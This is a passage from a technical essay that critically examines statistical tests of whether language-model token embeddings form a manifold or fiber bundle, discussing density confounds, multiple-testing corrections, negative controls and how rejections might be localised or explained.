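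The token test can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the circle is so large that a short arc is almost straight, and that it has one token per millimetre on its sparse half and three on its dense half. A token on the sparse half lies 10 mm from the point where the density changes.

| Distance r (mm) | Tokens within r | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
| just over 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 60 | 1.33 |
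| 40 | 140 | 1.14 |

The slope doubles at 10 mm, as it would if the line became a surface there. With enough tokens, the test would reject both the manifold and the fiber bundle hypotheses, even though the circle is smooth and has no edges. A steep but gradual rise in density would have almost the same effect.

In a flat space of m dimensions, away from any edges, the slope is

m + (change in ln ρ) / (change in ln r),

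where ρ is the average density of tokens within distance r. The counts give only the sum, so they cannot separate dimension from density. A density that rises steadily in one direction does no harm, because the thinner side of the ball offsets the denser side. But in GPT-2 the 10th and 1,000th neighbours of a token can be as close together as 3.6 and 4.0, a change of only 0.105 in ln r. If the average density doubled over that range, the slope would be 6.6 higher on average.

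Clusters could cause rejections too. Suppose 100 tokens fill a disc of radius 1 cm around a token, on a flat sheet that otherwise has one token per square centimetre. The slope is 2 inside the cluster, falls to 0.06 just outside it, then rises to 1.5 at 10 cm and 1.9 at 30 cm. The curve for "$" in GPT-2 has the same pattern.

Real embeddings do form clusters. Quigley searched samples of 20,000 words from the Word2Vec and GloVe word embeddings and found dense groups containing about 5% of the words in each sample. One Word2Vec group consists of surnames, and one GloVe group of small decimal numbers. Neither set of embeddings comes from a language model, but GPT-2's embeddings are also uneven. Some are unusually short, and Quemy found these among the nearest neighbours of typical tokens.

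Robinson and colleagues have a partial defence. The proof of their Theorem 1 works for any smooth density, because the density hardly changes at small enough distances. Aaron and Cholaquidis rely on the same idea when they require neighbourhoods to shrink as the sample grows. But in 50 dimensions, halving the distance to the tenth neighbour takes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary is fixed, so researchers can't check whether a corner would disappear at smaller distances.

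Another test for singularities, *HADES* (2023), explicitly assumes even density. It compares each point's neighbourhood with an evenly filled flat disc and labels the point as probably singular if the two differ too much. A point in a smooth but unevenly filled neighbourhood could therefore get the same label.

### The cut-off for reach

Robinson and colleagues chose the assumed reach, the test's distance cut-off, by inspecting the volume-growth curves of a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, the test can reject even when the space is smooth.

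Suppose two flat parallel sheets lie 1 cm apart, with tokens spread evenly over both. Their combined reach is 0.5 cm. The number of tokens within distance r of a given token grows as r² until r reaches 1 cm. The second sheet then comes within range, and the slope of the count on a log-log plot jumps from 2 to 4. At 2 cm it is still about 2.3. If we set the cut-off at 2 cm, we could reject both hypotheses even though the sheets are perfectly flat.

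Robinson and colleagues reply that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, any manifold that fits the data well will have high curvature. This is a good answer if tight bending causes the small reach, because a rejection would still show that the space is not gently curved, which matters to anyone who relies on distances along it. But Aamari and colleagues proved that a small reach can also come from two parts of a space lying close together, as with the two sheets, which have no curvature. The reply does not cover this case.

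The reply also means that a rejection supports only the claim that the token subspace is not a manifold with reach above the cut-off. The published abstract goes further, concluding that the subspace is probably not a fiber bundle "and hence also not a manifold". On their poster, Robinson and colleagues rule out only a "low curvature manifold", which is closer to what they tested, but they don't qualify their claim about fiber bundles in the same way.

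Someone who chooses the cut-off from the curves can move it to include or exclude corners they see in the plots, and the p-values don't account for that choice. Reporting the number of rejections at several cut-offs would show how much that number depends on the cut-off.

It may also be hard to find a suitable cut-off for GPT-2, because Theorem 1 needs distances much smaller than the reach. Quemy's explanation of the near-ties implies that a typical token's nearest neighbours are about one typical embedding length away. A finite manifold without edges cannot have a reach greater than the radius of a ball that contains it, so if the space stays within, say, 1.5 typical lengths of the origin, its reach is at most 1.5 typical lengths. The nearest neighbours are then about two-thirds of the largest possible reach away.

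### Independence and valid p-values

Tokens could be evenly spread without being independent. If they formed a square grid with 1 cm spacing, each would have four neighbours at 1 cm, four more at 1.41 cm and four more at 2 cm. The number of neighbours within a given distance would jump at each of those values and stay constant in between, so its graph would have corners even though the sheet is flat. Nobody expects embeddings to form a grid, but training adjusts them together, so there is no reason to assume they are independent.

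Even with independent and evenly spread tokens, the p-values could be wrong. If the procedure estimates the slope from three consecutive neighbours, the estimate will be enormous when they are almost equally far away. It would exceed six times the true slope about 4.5% of the time. Such frequent extreme values could make a detector designed for normal noise raise many more false alarms than it should. Using more widely spaced neighbours would reduce the problem.

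Aaron and Cholaquidis designed their test to have a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Their simulations show how poorly a test can perform when its guarantee holds only for large samples.

| Smooth shape without edges | 100 points | 500 points | 1,000 points | 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (2-dimensional) | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Torus | 100% | 27.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Trefoil knot | 100% | 12.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

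With 100 points, the test always reported an edge on the torus and the knot, though neither has one, because the neighbourhoods were too large for the shapes to look flat within them. These shapes have only one or two dimensions, so 50,257 tokens may be far too few for a similar guarantee to hold in 50 dimensions.

### How many tokens were rejected

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. If the null hypothesis were true at every token and they did not correct for the number of tests, they would still reject the hypothesis at about one token in a thousand.

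| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Smallest p-value | Fiber bundle rejections (smaller radius, larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0, 0 |

Robinson and colleagues say in their abstract that the null hypothesis is "frequently rejected". They reject the manifold hypothesis at 195 of 164,543 tokens (0.12%), using a significance level of 0.1%. If these results are not corrected for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about 165 rejections. The counts for Llemma and Pythia would then be consistent with chance. Chance would produce a count as high as GPT-2's only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent, but they are not, because neighbouring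 tokens share many of the same distances.

The count for GPT-2 may also be slightly too high. The list includes "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, with different p-values, so its entries may be changes of slope rather than distinct tokens. In that case, chance would produce more than 50 rejections if each curve has several opportunities for a false alarm.

Only 23 of the 195 rejections also contradict the fiber bundle hypothesis, so the other 172 should be decreases in slope, which the edges of a flat strip would also cause. If noise caused all 195 and was equally likely to raise or lower the slope, we would expect about 97 increases. So either many of the decreases are real or the procedure produces false decreases more easily than false increases. The second is plausible because the curves generally get less steep with distance.

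### Whether the p-values are corrected

The first version of the paper says that Robinson and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Later versions say only that the p-values account for multiple testing. What the results mean depends on which tests the correction covers.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With 50,257 tests, a p-value must be at most 0.001/50,257, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, to remain significant at 0.001. The probability of any false rejection in the whole vocabulary is then at most 0.1%. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by 50,257, the next smallest by 50,256 and so on, and stops rejecting at the first product above 0.001. It gives the same guarantee and sometimes rejects more hypotheses, though the difference is tiny here.

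If the listed p-values are corrected across all the tokens in a model, the comparison with chance does not apply. All 195 rejections would stand, and the probability of any false rejection would be at most 0.1% per model, provided the original p-values were valid. If the listed p-values are uncorrected, most of the rejections could be false.

The p-values in the lists can help us tell chance rejections from real irregularities. When the null hypothesis is true, uncorrected p-values are evenly spread, so half of the chance rejections should fall between 0.0005 and 0.001. Real irregularities would mostly add smaller p-values.

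| Model | Listed p-values below 0.0005 | Expected by chance | Listed p-values from 0.0005 to 0.001 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Llemma 7B | 28 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 33 | 25 | 21 | 25 |

In GPT-2, Mistral and Pythia, the number of p-values in the upper half of the range is close to the one per 2,000 tokens that uncorrected tests would produce by chance. Corrected p-values could match that rate only by coincidence. Llemma doesn't fit the pattern because it has far too few p-values in the upper half. Its nearly vertical curves may make the detector less likely to report small changes, or there may be another reason.

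The main evidence that the p-values were corrected across tokens is Robinson and colleagues' own description. They say the p-values in their summary of results account for multiple testing, and the smallest of these match the smallest in the full lists. But the correction could have covered only the several positions along each token's curve, and not the thousands of tokens. Their description would then be true, and there would still be about 50 chance rejections in GPT-2. The lists look more like p-values without a correction across tokens, though the evidence does not settle the question.

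### Which claims would survive a correction

If there was no correction across tokens, we can apply one by multiplying each model's smallest listed p-value by its number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues do not report this calculation.

| Model | Manifold hypothesis | Fiber bundle hypothesis | Manifold rejections left at α = 0.05 (Holm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.00014 | 1 | 3 |
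| Mistral 7B | 0.0077 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.0081 | no rejections | 1 |

The claim that the null hypothesis fails somewhere in each vocabulary is fairly well supported. The corrected p-values are below 0.01 in all four models, though only Llemma's result is significant at the original level of 0.001. Support for the claim that it fails at the listed tokens is much weaker, since only seven of the 195 manifold rejections remain after correction, even at α = 0.05.

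After accounting for chance, the tests reject the fiber bundle hypothesis at only one token, which is in GPT-2. Robinson and colleagues conclude that three of the four models violate the hypothesis, but the smallest p-values for Llemma and Mistral are about 0.0002 and 0.00008. With 32,016 tests, we would expect chance alone to produce p-values that small several times in each model if the test counted changes in both directions, and about half as often if it counted only increases.

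A less strict correction might keep more tokens, but no correction can identify which of the tokens it keeps are false alarms. If chance produced 50 of GPT-2's 68 rejections, a token picked at random from those 68 would have about a 26% probability of being a real exception to the null hypothesis.

The seven surviving results also depend on how the detector models the extreme tail of the noise. A p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁸ is accurate only if that model is right about events that happen once in tens of millions of tests. If extreme slopes are more common than the model predicts, these results could be false alarms too. Even if the p-values are right, uneven density or a small reach could have caused the results.

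### Varying dimension and the global claim

Robinson and colleagues also argue against a global manifold on grounds that don't depend on the number of rejections. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates of dimension vary greatly from token to token. At small radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates are at or below 20 and a quarter are at or above 531. They conclude that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold.

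The argument would work if we knew the true dimensions. Random error in the slopes is too small to explain a range like GPT-2's. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used their own measure and also found that dimensions vary among tokens, with similar patterns across models. The variation is therefore unlikely to be only noise.

But the estimates also depend on how densely the tokens are packed. Quigley ran a standard estimator on points from a single normal distribution, projected onto a sphere. With 2,000 points, the estimated dimension was 63.8. With 50 points drawn the same way, it was 31.7, although the dimension of the underlying space had not changed. The estimator always used 20 neighbours, and with fewer points those neighbours were farther away. Sparse regions of a vocabulary could similarly appear to have fewer dimensions than dense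 ones.

Lee et al. also found that tokens with low dimension estimates often belong to clusters of related meaning, while tokens with high estimates do not. This could reflect a real difference in dimension, but a cluster with a gap around it would also lower the slope. In their 2024 paper on the token space, Robinson et al. estimated a dimension of zero for many numeric tokens in Llemma and Mistral, and described these tokens as isolated. A slope of zero over some range of distances shows only that no additional tokens lie in that range.

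Removing the shortest embeddings sharply lowered Quemy's median estimate for GPT-2 at small radii. But deleting tokens from a smooth space cannot change its dimension, so at least one of the two medians must be a poor estimate of it. In Llemma, the estimates at small radii hardly vary, with all three quartiles at the maximum of 4,096. The evidence of variation comes from larger radii, where the quartiles are 8, 11 and 14.

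The estimates alone also can't rule out a manifold, because the full 768-dimensional space is a manifold, and a smooth density on it with a small peak around each token would make positions very similar to the observed ones likely. The global claim therefore needs a limit on how sharply the density may vary. With such a limit, estimates as different as 20 and 531 could be strong evidence against a single manifold, but Robinson and colleagues do not specify a limit.

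*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts their result as a reason to give up a single global manifold. It instead assumes that some smooth manifold approximates the embeddings in every sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meaning. This assumption may help in building a model, but it is too weak to test without a minimum reach.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a case in which the effect under study should be absent. If an analysis still finds the effect, it is picking up something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The researchers had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number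 of tests.

The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its learned parameters with random values. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over the tokens in each sentence. For each layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several directions did at p < 0.05, without correction for multiple tests. A simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, although the network had learned nothing about language.

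The individual correlations are weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for multiple testing. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. Comparing a trained network with chance would therefore exaggerate what it had learned, so the paper recommends comparing it with randomised networks. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 networks.

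Earlier researchers had found that categories form regular shapes inside a language model, and that the directions for broader and narrower concepts are perpendicular in a particular way. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used random concepts as a control and found the same patterns. The patterns appeared even for concepts with opposite meanings. They traced this to a step in the analysis that rescales a high-dimensional space so that almost all directions become nearly perpendicular.

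*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a network's internal representations as a control. This control would not be useful for the token test. A rotation leaves every distance between embeddings unchanged, so the test would give the same results.

Replacing GPT-2's embeddings with independent random numbers from a normal distribution would be more informative. The random embeddings would lie in a flat 768-dimensional space without edges, but would be denser near the centre. For a typical token, the slope would fall from about 160 at the 10th neighbour to about 105 at the 1,000th, even though the dimension is 768 throughout. If the detector treated this gradual decline as background, the number of rejections would stay near the chance level. Many more rejections would show that uneven density alone can cause them.

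Running the test on 50,257 points scattered over a smooth shape, with no irregularities planted, would check the p-values. If the shape were a sphere of about 50 dimensions with a radius well above the cut-off for reach, the null hypothesis would be very nearly true at every point. With valid p-values and a correction across tokens, at least 999 out of 1,000 such sets of points should produce no rejections. Without the correction, each set should produce about 50. A few runs would therefore show whether the published p-values include the correction, or whether the false alarm rate is wrong either way.

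Trained embeddings differ from random points in many ways, so comparing the two cannot show whether a pattern comes from language. To address this, Quigley trained two kinds of word embeddings on Wikipedia text, then again on copies with the words shuffled. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its context. The embeddings trained on normal text had flatter volume-growth curves over large distances than random points with the same covariance. Those trained on shuffled text showed 87% to 88% of this difference, so most of it came from word frequency and the training method.

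At small distances, the result was the opposite. The embeddings trained on normal text had a much lower estimated dimension than the random clouds, and shuffling removed at least 87% of that difference. Context therefore seems to shape a word's nearest neighbours, while frequency and training shape the wider cloud. The token test checks whether the slope changes with distance, so a corner could appear where the main influence changes from context to frequency and training. Retraining GPT-2 on shuffled text and repeating the test would show how many of its 68 rejections depend on the context in real language.

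## What a rejection at one token locates

If neither noise nor uneven density explains a rejection, the space is irregular somewhere within the tested distance of the token. The token itself may still lie where the space is regular.

### What "at a token" means

The procedure tests a token by counting the tokens within increasing distances of it, so the token is only the centre of the ball. The radius at which the slope changes shows roughly how far the irregularity is from the token. In the illustration with "¢", the slope changes near 3.9, so there are more or fewer tokens about 3.9 away from "¢" than the counts at shorter distances suggest.

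Robinson and colleagues are inconsistent about where the irregularity lies. In their abstract they place it in a neighbourhood of the token, and they describe the one for "¢" as lying at a distance of roughly 3.9. Both descriptions fit the test. But in their discussion they define irregularities as the "tokens that cause rejections", which places the irregularity at the token itself, the centre of the ball.

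A token is unlikely to sit exactly on a singularity. *HADES* points out that a crossing or an edge takes up no volume, so a point drawn at random from the space has zero probability of landing on it. Unless training pushes tokens onto singularities, when a singularity causes the test to reject at a token, the token will be near the singularity rather than exactly on it.

The curve also gives no direction, because tokens at the same distance count equally whichever side they are on. For example, in their proof of a theorem on volume-growth curves, Curry and colleagues build a space by gluing half-discs together in a chain, attaching the centre of the second to the top of the first. If we measure distances along the space, every point on the first half-disc's curved rim is equally far from its centre, so we could attach the second half-disc anywhere on that rim without changing the curve measured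 from that centre.

The embedding matrix contains the missing directions, so a researcher could list the tokens at distances between 3.85 and 3.95 from "¢" and check whether they lie mostly on one side, but this would be a separate analysis.

In the plot of Mistral 7B, Robinson and colleagues label "ember" and "P" as possible cusps, and ":" and "ly" as possible pinch points. Of these four, only "ember" is on their list of tokens where they reject the manifold hypothesis. If the labelled shapes are real, the rejection at "ember" could come from a cusp there or from a pinch point some distance away.

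### One irregularity and many rejections

Suppose two long straight lines cross at right angles, each with 100 tokens per centimetre, and the test uses distances up to 4 cm. The crossing is the only singularity. The table shows how many tokens lie within each distance of three tokens on the same line.

| Distance r (cm) | From a token at the crossing | From a token 1 cm away | From a token 2 cm away |
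|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 746 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,575 | 1,493 |

On a single line, the number of tokens within a given distance doubles whenever the distance doubles. For the token 1 cm from the crossing, the count almost quadruples between 1 and 2 cm because the second line comes within range. The same happens between 2 and 4 cm for the token 2 cm from the crossing. A good test should reject both hypotheses for most of the 800 tokens between 1 and 3 cm from the crossing, so one irregularity could produce hundreds of rejections.

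The test does not reject at the token on the crossing, because that token's neighbour count doubles every time the radius doubles. It would also usually miss the crossing at the 40 or so tokens within 1 mm of it. Each of these has at most 20 neighbours closer than the crossing, which is too few to establish the original slope. The test is therefore least likely to reject at the tokens nearest to the irregularity.

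Curry and Speranzon (2026) give an example with a similar pattern in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*. They scatter points over a square room and a winding corridor that leads out of it. From a point in the corridor, the slope starts at 1 and rises at a distance of about 0.3, where the ball reaches the room. From the junction of the corridor and the room, the slope is close to 2, much as it is from the middle of the room. They warn that estimates of local dimension can miss points like this junction.

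The 68 rejections in GPT-2 therefore do not imply 68 irregularities. The distances between tokens could show that two rejections have different sources. For example, if the source must lie within 3.9 of one token and within 3.8 of another, the two tokens cannot share a source if they are more than 7.7 apart. But Quemy's account of the near-ties implies that typical GPT-2 tokens are only about 5 to 6 apart, so this check would rarely rule out a shared source.

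Combining rejections at several tokens to locate a shared irregularity would be even harder. Locating a point in 768 dimensions generally takes its exact distances from 769 tokens. Fewer would be enough if we knew the point lay in a particular lower-dimensional subspace, but the test does not identify one.

### What limits the resolution

Neighbouring tokens often share neighbours, and when they do, their curves partly repeat the same information. In a plane, two discs of radius 3.9 whose centres are 3.6 apart share about 43% of their area. In an evenly filled space of 53 dimensions, two balls with the same radius and distance between centres share less than 0.1% of their volume, so we might expect tests at different tokens there to be nearly independent.

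But real embeddings are not evenly spread. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) studied hubs, which they defined as points that are among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They found hubs when they compared vectors inside language models, including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, by Euclidean distance. They studied the vectors that models use to choose output tokens, but expected similar results for input embeddings. GPT-2's unusually short embeddings seem to be hubs, since Quemy found them among the nearest neighbours of typical tokens. An odd gap or cluster among a few hubs could therefore change the slope for thousands of tokens that are far from one another.

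Distances between points in many dimensions also tend to be similar, so near and far are hard to tell apart. Nielsen and colleagues drew pairs of random points from a normal distribution. In three dimensions the distances varied widely, but in 300 dimensions none was below 20 and most were near 25. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which points are closest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same narrowing with several other distributions, but Nielsen and colleagues did not see it in every comparison of language-model vectors.

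In high dimensions, the radius of a slope change is also a less reliable guide to the distance to the irregularity. In the earlier example of two flat parallel sheets 1 cm apart, the slope jumps at exactly that distance. If the sheets are 50-dimensional, a ball that has just reached the second sheet covers only a small part of it, with almost no volume. The slope rises from 50 to a maximum of about 50.6, at a distance of about 4.5 cm. The test would almost certainly miss such a small rise, and if it did find one, the radius would greatly overstate the distance to the second sheet. A slope change near 3.9 therefore shows where the counts change, but the part of the space responsible could begin much closer.

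The radius also depends on the choice of Euclidean distance. Stretching the space cannot create or remove a crossing, but it can change the tokens at which a crossing makes the test reject. Suppose we stretch the crossing lines horizontally to three times their length. A token on the horizontal line that was 2 cm from the crossing is now 6 cm away, so if the cut-off stays at 4 cm, the test no longer rejects there.

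*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) showed that such a stretch need not affect what a network does. In small image classifiers, Cain multiplied the vectors in one layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer to undo the change. The predictions stayed the same, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours, measured by angle, did not. On average, 72% of the neighbours that appeared in either the old or the new list appeared in both. This means that about 16% of each list was replaced, not roughly 28% as Cain concludes.

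Cain's argument does not fully apply to GPT-2, because GPT-2's later layers rescale each vector according to its overall size and so could not fully undo an arbitrary stretch. Euclidean distance is therefore less arbitrary for GPT-2's embeddings than for Cain's networks, but other measures are also reasonable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", which adjusts for correlations between directions so that independent concepts tend to be perpendicular. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that no similarity measure works best for all text embeddings, and that the choice matters most when a few directions contain much of the variation. Repeating the token test with several distances would show which rejections depend on using Euclidean distance.

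### Following dimension through a game

Curry and colleagues call a point's volume-growth curve its volume growth transform. In their study of the coin-collecting agent, each point represents an image from a game, so they can match its position in the embedding space to a moment in that game.

They sorted the images into four groups by estimated dimension, from 6–8 up to 14–21, and looked at 20 random images from each. The low-dimension images mostly came from the start of a game or showed few spotlights, while the high-dimension images often showed many. They then followed the estimate through two games, and in both it rose sharply around the time the agent collected each coin. In the first game it was highest at step 12, when a second spotlight appeared and the agent could either avoid it or head for the coin. They suggest that the number of options the agent has affects the dimension more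 than the number of spotlights does.

This makes the results easier to interpret than a list of tokens, but the location is less precise than a single step suggests. Each estimate comes from the 50th to 90th nearest images, so it describes a region containing about 2% of all images, many of them from other games. Two games are also too few to show that dimension usually rises near a coin. In the second game, the highest estimate came when four spotlights were visible, which fits an explanation based on spotlights at least as well as one based on options.

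Curry and colleagues also interpret a sharp increase in slope as a sign that the token is on a "flare", a lower-dimensional piece that sticks out of a higher-dimensional bulk. A token on a flare near the bulk would show this increase, but so would a token near the crossing of two lines, even though the lines have the same dimension.

### HADES and the neck of an hourglass

HADES, a singularity detector, tests each point's neighbourhood at a single chosen radius. It finds the flat subspace that contains most of the variation among the neighbouring points, projects them onto it, and calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that they evenly fill a disc of the same dimension. Where two lines cross, the neighbourhood looks like a plus sign, so HADES should flag the token that the volume-growth curve misses.

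*HADES* proves a result for two smooth shapes of equal dimension that cross at an angle. With enough data and suitable settings, points closer to the crossing than some multiple of the radius get high scores, and points farther away than a larger multiple get low scores. It is unclear whether to call the points in between singular, because their neighbourhoods include only a little of the second shape.

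In simulations, HADES counted as correct if it gave higher scores to points within half a neighborhood radius of a singularity than to points farther away. On every artificial shape tested, a random nearby point scored higher than a random farther one at least 89% of the time. But the neighborhood radius had to grow with the dimension to capture enough points. For a solid ball of radius 1, whose edge counts as singular, the neighborhood radius was 0.02 in one dimension and about 0.46 in five. Points within half that distance of the edge make up about 1% of the one-dimensional ball and about 73% of the five-dimensional one. HADES could therefore rank points well in five dimensions without narrowing down the singularity's location much.

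Curry and Speranzon used HADES to study agents trained on two games. They scored each run by how well it satisfied a formula in temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. In the first game the agent had to be in a green square at some point during a set period. In the second it also had to stay out of a red square throughout. They recorded 48,500 embeddings of game images from 250 runs. Many were identical, which left about 7,600 distinct embeddings for the first game and 12,000 for the second.

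For the first game, they reduced the embeddings from 256 dimensions to 100 and ran HADES. In a three-dimensional plot, the points HADES flagged were concentrated at the neck of a rough hourglass. One half contained images from the period when the agent had to visit the green square, and the other half contained those from before and after that period. They also grouped the original embeddings by how the slope of the volume-growth curve changed with distance, which also picked out the neck.

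The agreement between the two methods is evidence that something unusual happens where the halves come closest, but it is weaker evidence of a pinch point. Curry and Speranzon also describe the two halves as clearly separated, and the plot could make a gap look like a neck. They write that HADES rejected the flagged points "with statistical certainty", which is too strong. HADES sets its p-value threshold by finding a bend in the distribution of p-values, so its labels do not have a fixed false alarm rate.

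Running HADES on the embeddings from the second game required more memory than was available. Curry and Speranzon therefore relied on plots and on grouping the curves, which again suggested an hourglass. They rightly call their claim about this game "weaker", because a program asked to sort points into two groups will return two groups for any data set, so the grouping could not have shown that there was no special region. On their artificial hourglass, HADES found the neck accurately, while an older grouping method based on dimension missed it.

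### CUTTIE and groups without a guilty member

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* introduces CUTTIE, a method for locating information that only some of a layer's units carry. How precisely it can do this depends on the data. CUTTIE first arranges the units in a tree by grouping those whose scores, such as their activity, are strongly correlated. The top of the tree is the whole layer, which splits into smaller and smaller clusters until each contains a single unit.

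Testing starts at the top. CUTTIE tests a cluster only if it has rejected the null hypothesis for the larger cluster that contains it. In a layer of M units, it rejects for a cluster of size k if

p ≤ αk/M.

With α = 0.05 and 32 units, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, about 0.003 for a pair and about 0.0016 for a single unit. If the p-values are valid, the probability of any false rejection in the tree is at most α. The smallest clusters CUTTIE rejects show how far it could narrow down the location.

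CUTTIE can reject for a pair without rejecting for either member. One reason is that the threshold is stricter for single units. If the pair and both its members have p-values of 0.002, CUTTIE rejects only for the pair.

The other reason would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose two units are exact copies, and no other unit carries their information. The null hypothesis that the first unit adds nothing to the rest of the layer is true, because the rest includes the second unit. The matching hypothesis for the second unit is true for the same reason. But the null hypothesis for the pair is false, because the remaining units don't carry the pair's information. These hypotheses don't contradict each other, because each compares a cluster with a different remainder.

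The researchers tested imperfect copies in a simulation with artificial DNA sequences and a network in which each unit detected one short pattern. In four pairs of units, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.9, so they disagreed in only about 4% of sequences. With 200 sequences, half of which were used to build the tree, about four disagreements were left to help tell the units apart. CUTTIE still rejected for the pair or one of its members in almost every case. It reliably rejected for single units only with at least 2,000 sequences when it used the units' activity, or 4,000 when it used scores for each unit's contribution to the network's output.

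The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts which parts of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units across five layers. The probability of any false rejection was at most 2.5% if the p-values were valid.

A similar approach could suit the token test, because a region may be irregular even if we cannot say which of its tokens is closest to the fault. But CUTTIE's guarantee depends on building the tree from different data than it uses for testing, and GPT-2 has only one embedding matrix. If we grouped tokens by the same distances the test uses, we might choose groups that look irregular by chance. Grouping them by spelling or part of speech would avoid this, but the tokens in each group might be scattered across the space, so a rejection for a group would not locate a region.

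## Why a located irregularity is not an explanation

Even if a rejection is real and we know roughly where the irregularity lies, we don't know what shape the space has there, or what in the language or the training produced that shape. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection gives no evidence "as to the type of singularity", and that researchers must work out the type afterwards if they can. They slightly overstate the result when they write that rejecting regularity implies a singularity, because they define an irregularity as either a singularity or high curvature.

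### Rival accounts of one rejection

At least six features of a space or its tokens could change the slope of a volume-growth curve enough for the test to reject the null hypothesis. To tell them apart, we would have to find the spot responsible and look at how the tokens around it are arranged. The table shows what we would see if the space were made of surfaces.

| Feature | Tokens around the spot | On looking closer |
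|---|---|---|
| Pinch point | fill two or more separate sheets | the sheets still meet only at the spot |
| Cusp | all lie within a narrow range of directions | the range gets narrower |
| Edge | fill half of a flat sheet | they still fill half |
| Change of dimension | fill a sheet on one side and a line on the other | the mixture remains |
| High curvature | fill a bent sheet | the sheet looks flatter |
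| Uneven density | fill a flat sheet, more thickly in some places | the density looks more even, if it varies smoothly |

Any two of these features differ in at least one column. For example, an edge and a cusp both leave the tokens on one side, but only the cusp narrows as we look closer. High curvature and uneven density both become harder to see at small distances, but at larger distances only the curved sheet bends away from a plane.

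The volume-growth curve records little of this, but it does show whether the slope rises or falls, and an edge mostly makes it fall. An edge could therefore plausibly explain the 172 rejections that contradict only the manifold hypothesis, but it probably doesn't explain the other 23. Examining a smaller neighbourhood is hardly possible in GPT-2, because a token's 10th neighbour can be almost as far away as its 1,000th. Researchers could examine the directions of the neighbours, which the embedding matrix contains, but a thousand tokens are very few for a sheet with 50 dimensions.

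Knowing which tokens are irregular does not explain why they are. A token might be irregular because it has several meanings, because it is a fragment of a word, or because it was rare in the training data. Tokens that fit only one of these descriptions would help distinguish the explanations. If multiple meanings are responsible, a common whole word such as "bank" should be irregular, which neither of the other explanations predicts. A common fragment that completes only one word would test the fragment explanation, and a rare whole word with one meaning would test the rarity explanation.

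Some evidence suggests that rare data may explain an irregularity. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* measured how far each token's embedding moved from its average position late in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so rarer tokens tended to move farther. The correlation was much weaker in two EuroBERT models, at about −0.2 and 0.1. If a rare token's position is partly noise, a gap or cluster near it may be noise too. Running the token test on several saved stages of one training run would help check this. An irregularity that comes from the language should persist across stages, while one that comes from unsettled positions should appear in some stages and not others.

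Numeric tokens could also cause an irregularity. Robinson and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-2's numeric tokens occupy a low-dimensional piece of the token space, flatter than the rest. The dimension would change where that piece meets the others, even if no token there had more than one meaning.

### The evidence on words with several meanings

The proposal about meanings comes from *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020), which starts with an imagined smooth space where every meaning has its own point. Giving all the meanings of "mole" a single vector glues several of these points together, which creates a pinch point. The vector for "mole" should be close to the vectors for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two should be far from each other. If we remove "mole" from a small neighbourhood around it, the rest should fall into separate pieces, one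 for each meaning.

They turned this idea into a score. For each word, they took only the directions to its nearest neighbours and measured how far apart those directions were. The score is proportional to the total length of the shortest network of links that joins all the directions. They trained fastText embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, on a text of 65 million words.

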